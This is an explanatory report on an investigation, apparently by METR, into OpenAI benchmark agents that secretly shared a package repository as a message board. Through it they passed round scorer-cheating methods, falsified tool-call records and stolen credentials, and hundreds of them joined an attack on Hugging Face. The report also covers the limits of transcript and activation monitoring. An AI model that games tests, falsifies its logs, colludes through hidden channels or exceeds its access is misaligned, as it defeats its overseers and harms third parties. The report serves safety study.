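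OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified vulnerability. According to the benchmark's creators, about 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they shared a repository for installing software packages. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create directories in the repository and that other agents could read the directory names. It used a directory name to ask for help.

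Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using these names as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, mostly to try to cheat the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face to look for information about how the scorer worked.

### What spread through the messages

METR traced several techniques from one agent to others. On July 9, one agent posted ready-to-use code for falsifying part of a command's recorded output. At least 30 agents had altered their records by the end of that day. At least three agents had apparently worked out a similar trick earlier, but their methods didn't spread. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds after succeeding, and METR suggests the others may not have packaged or advertised their work as well. This comparison is informal, and METR had to reconstruct the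 times, but it is some evidence that posting the code helped the technique spread.

The board also preserved information after agents had stopped. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent then assigned work to many others. When a technical fault reset an agent to an earlier state, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. After July 13, a period METR did not study, another group of agents found the board and adopted earlier agents' method for signing messages.

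It is harder to tell how much the messages changed what the agents were willing to do. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But these agents had already found a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, often while looking for a way to cheat. Nearly all were copies of two models (about 95% an internal research model, the rest GPT-5.6 Sol) and they had similar tasks, so they would probably have behaved somewhat alike even without the messages. Some habits had more than one origin. For instance, two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently.

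An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, 25 because of assignments from other agents, and 21 to help their peers. Agents could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the automated labels in detail.

METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests so readily. To measure the effect of the messages, someone would have to give copies of the model the same impossible task and vary only the messages on the board. METR could not query the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The report therefore supports the claim that methods, stolen credentials and assignments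 spread through messages, but it can't show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if the board had been empty.

An earlier event suggests that deleting stored text is not enough. In June, agents were leaving each other messages in the repository. On July 4, their heavy use of it caused an outage, which prompted a security investigation, and on July 6 OpenAI replaced the repository with a new copy, erasing the messages. By the evening of July 8, agents were communicating through the new copy. The conditions that had led agents to write the earlier messages remained, including the impossible tasks, the shared repository and whatever tendencies the models had from training.

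### Problems for anyone monitoring such a system

About 7% of the transcripts METR used contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or output differed from what had happened. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small tests of this kind, and the transcripts showed how they were set up, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases. A monitor that checks an agent's actions should therefore also use logs the agent can't reach, such as those kept by the server that receives its requests.

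Reading the messages one at a time would not have been enough either. The agents split files into hundreds or thousands of encoded fragments, and nearly 5,900 files took up more than a million entries on the board. Even the readable messages were hard to follow without knowing what each agent was working on. An operator would need a record of who wrote each piece of text and which sessions later read it, which ordinary chat logs don't provide.

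METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This used roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits, or about $300 per transcript, including the cost of analysing the message board. The copies produced over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

The analysing agents could also be influenced by their own context. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a misleading description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not find the analysing agents lying, but it worried that reading these transcripts might make collusion with other agents more salient to them. Anyone who uses one language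 model to monitor another should test the monitor on the kinds of hostile and persuasive text they expect the monitored model to read.

METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. METR's evidence about the internal model was text, including the model's written reasoning. The team could not rerun the model to study its activations because it had been deactivated.

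### What developers describe doing

Developers now combine several of these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists refusals learned in training, classifiers that check the whole system, and detection of past misuse from records. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations to detect cyber abuse.

Anthropic has used activations to search for problems in long records of a model's work. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts in which an internal feature's activity was at or above the 99th percentile. The flagged episodes included manipulation and attempts to bypass security. In one, a feature labelled as guilt and shame was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Such a threshold selects the most extreme cases for review, regardless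 of how many are harmful. The search also covered only contexts from training, and a customer's tools or documents can create different ones.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a follow-up investigation of deception by omission that included feature monitoring. In one incident, the model left out concerning instructions after a failure in the surrounding software. Interpretability helped to examine behaviour that testers had already noticed in a particular context, which is a more modest task than predicting what the model will do in a new one.

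*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises two further concerns about such assessments. Monitors of written reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down, and the models that graded Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so they may share its blind spots. The critique claims that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

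Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states part of its conclusion as a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. Comparing similar models is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but if the tests of Fable 5 left out some kind of context, the comparison alone won't show how Opus 5 behaves in that context.
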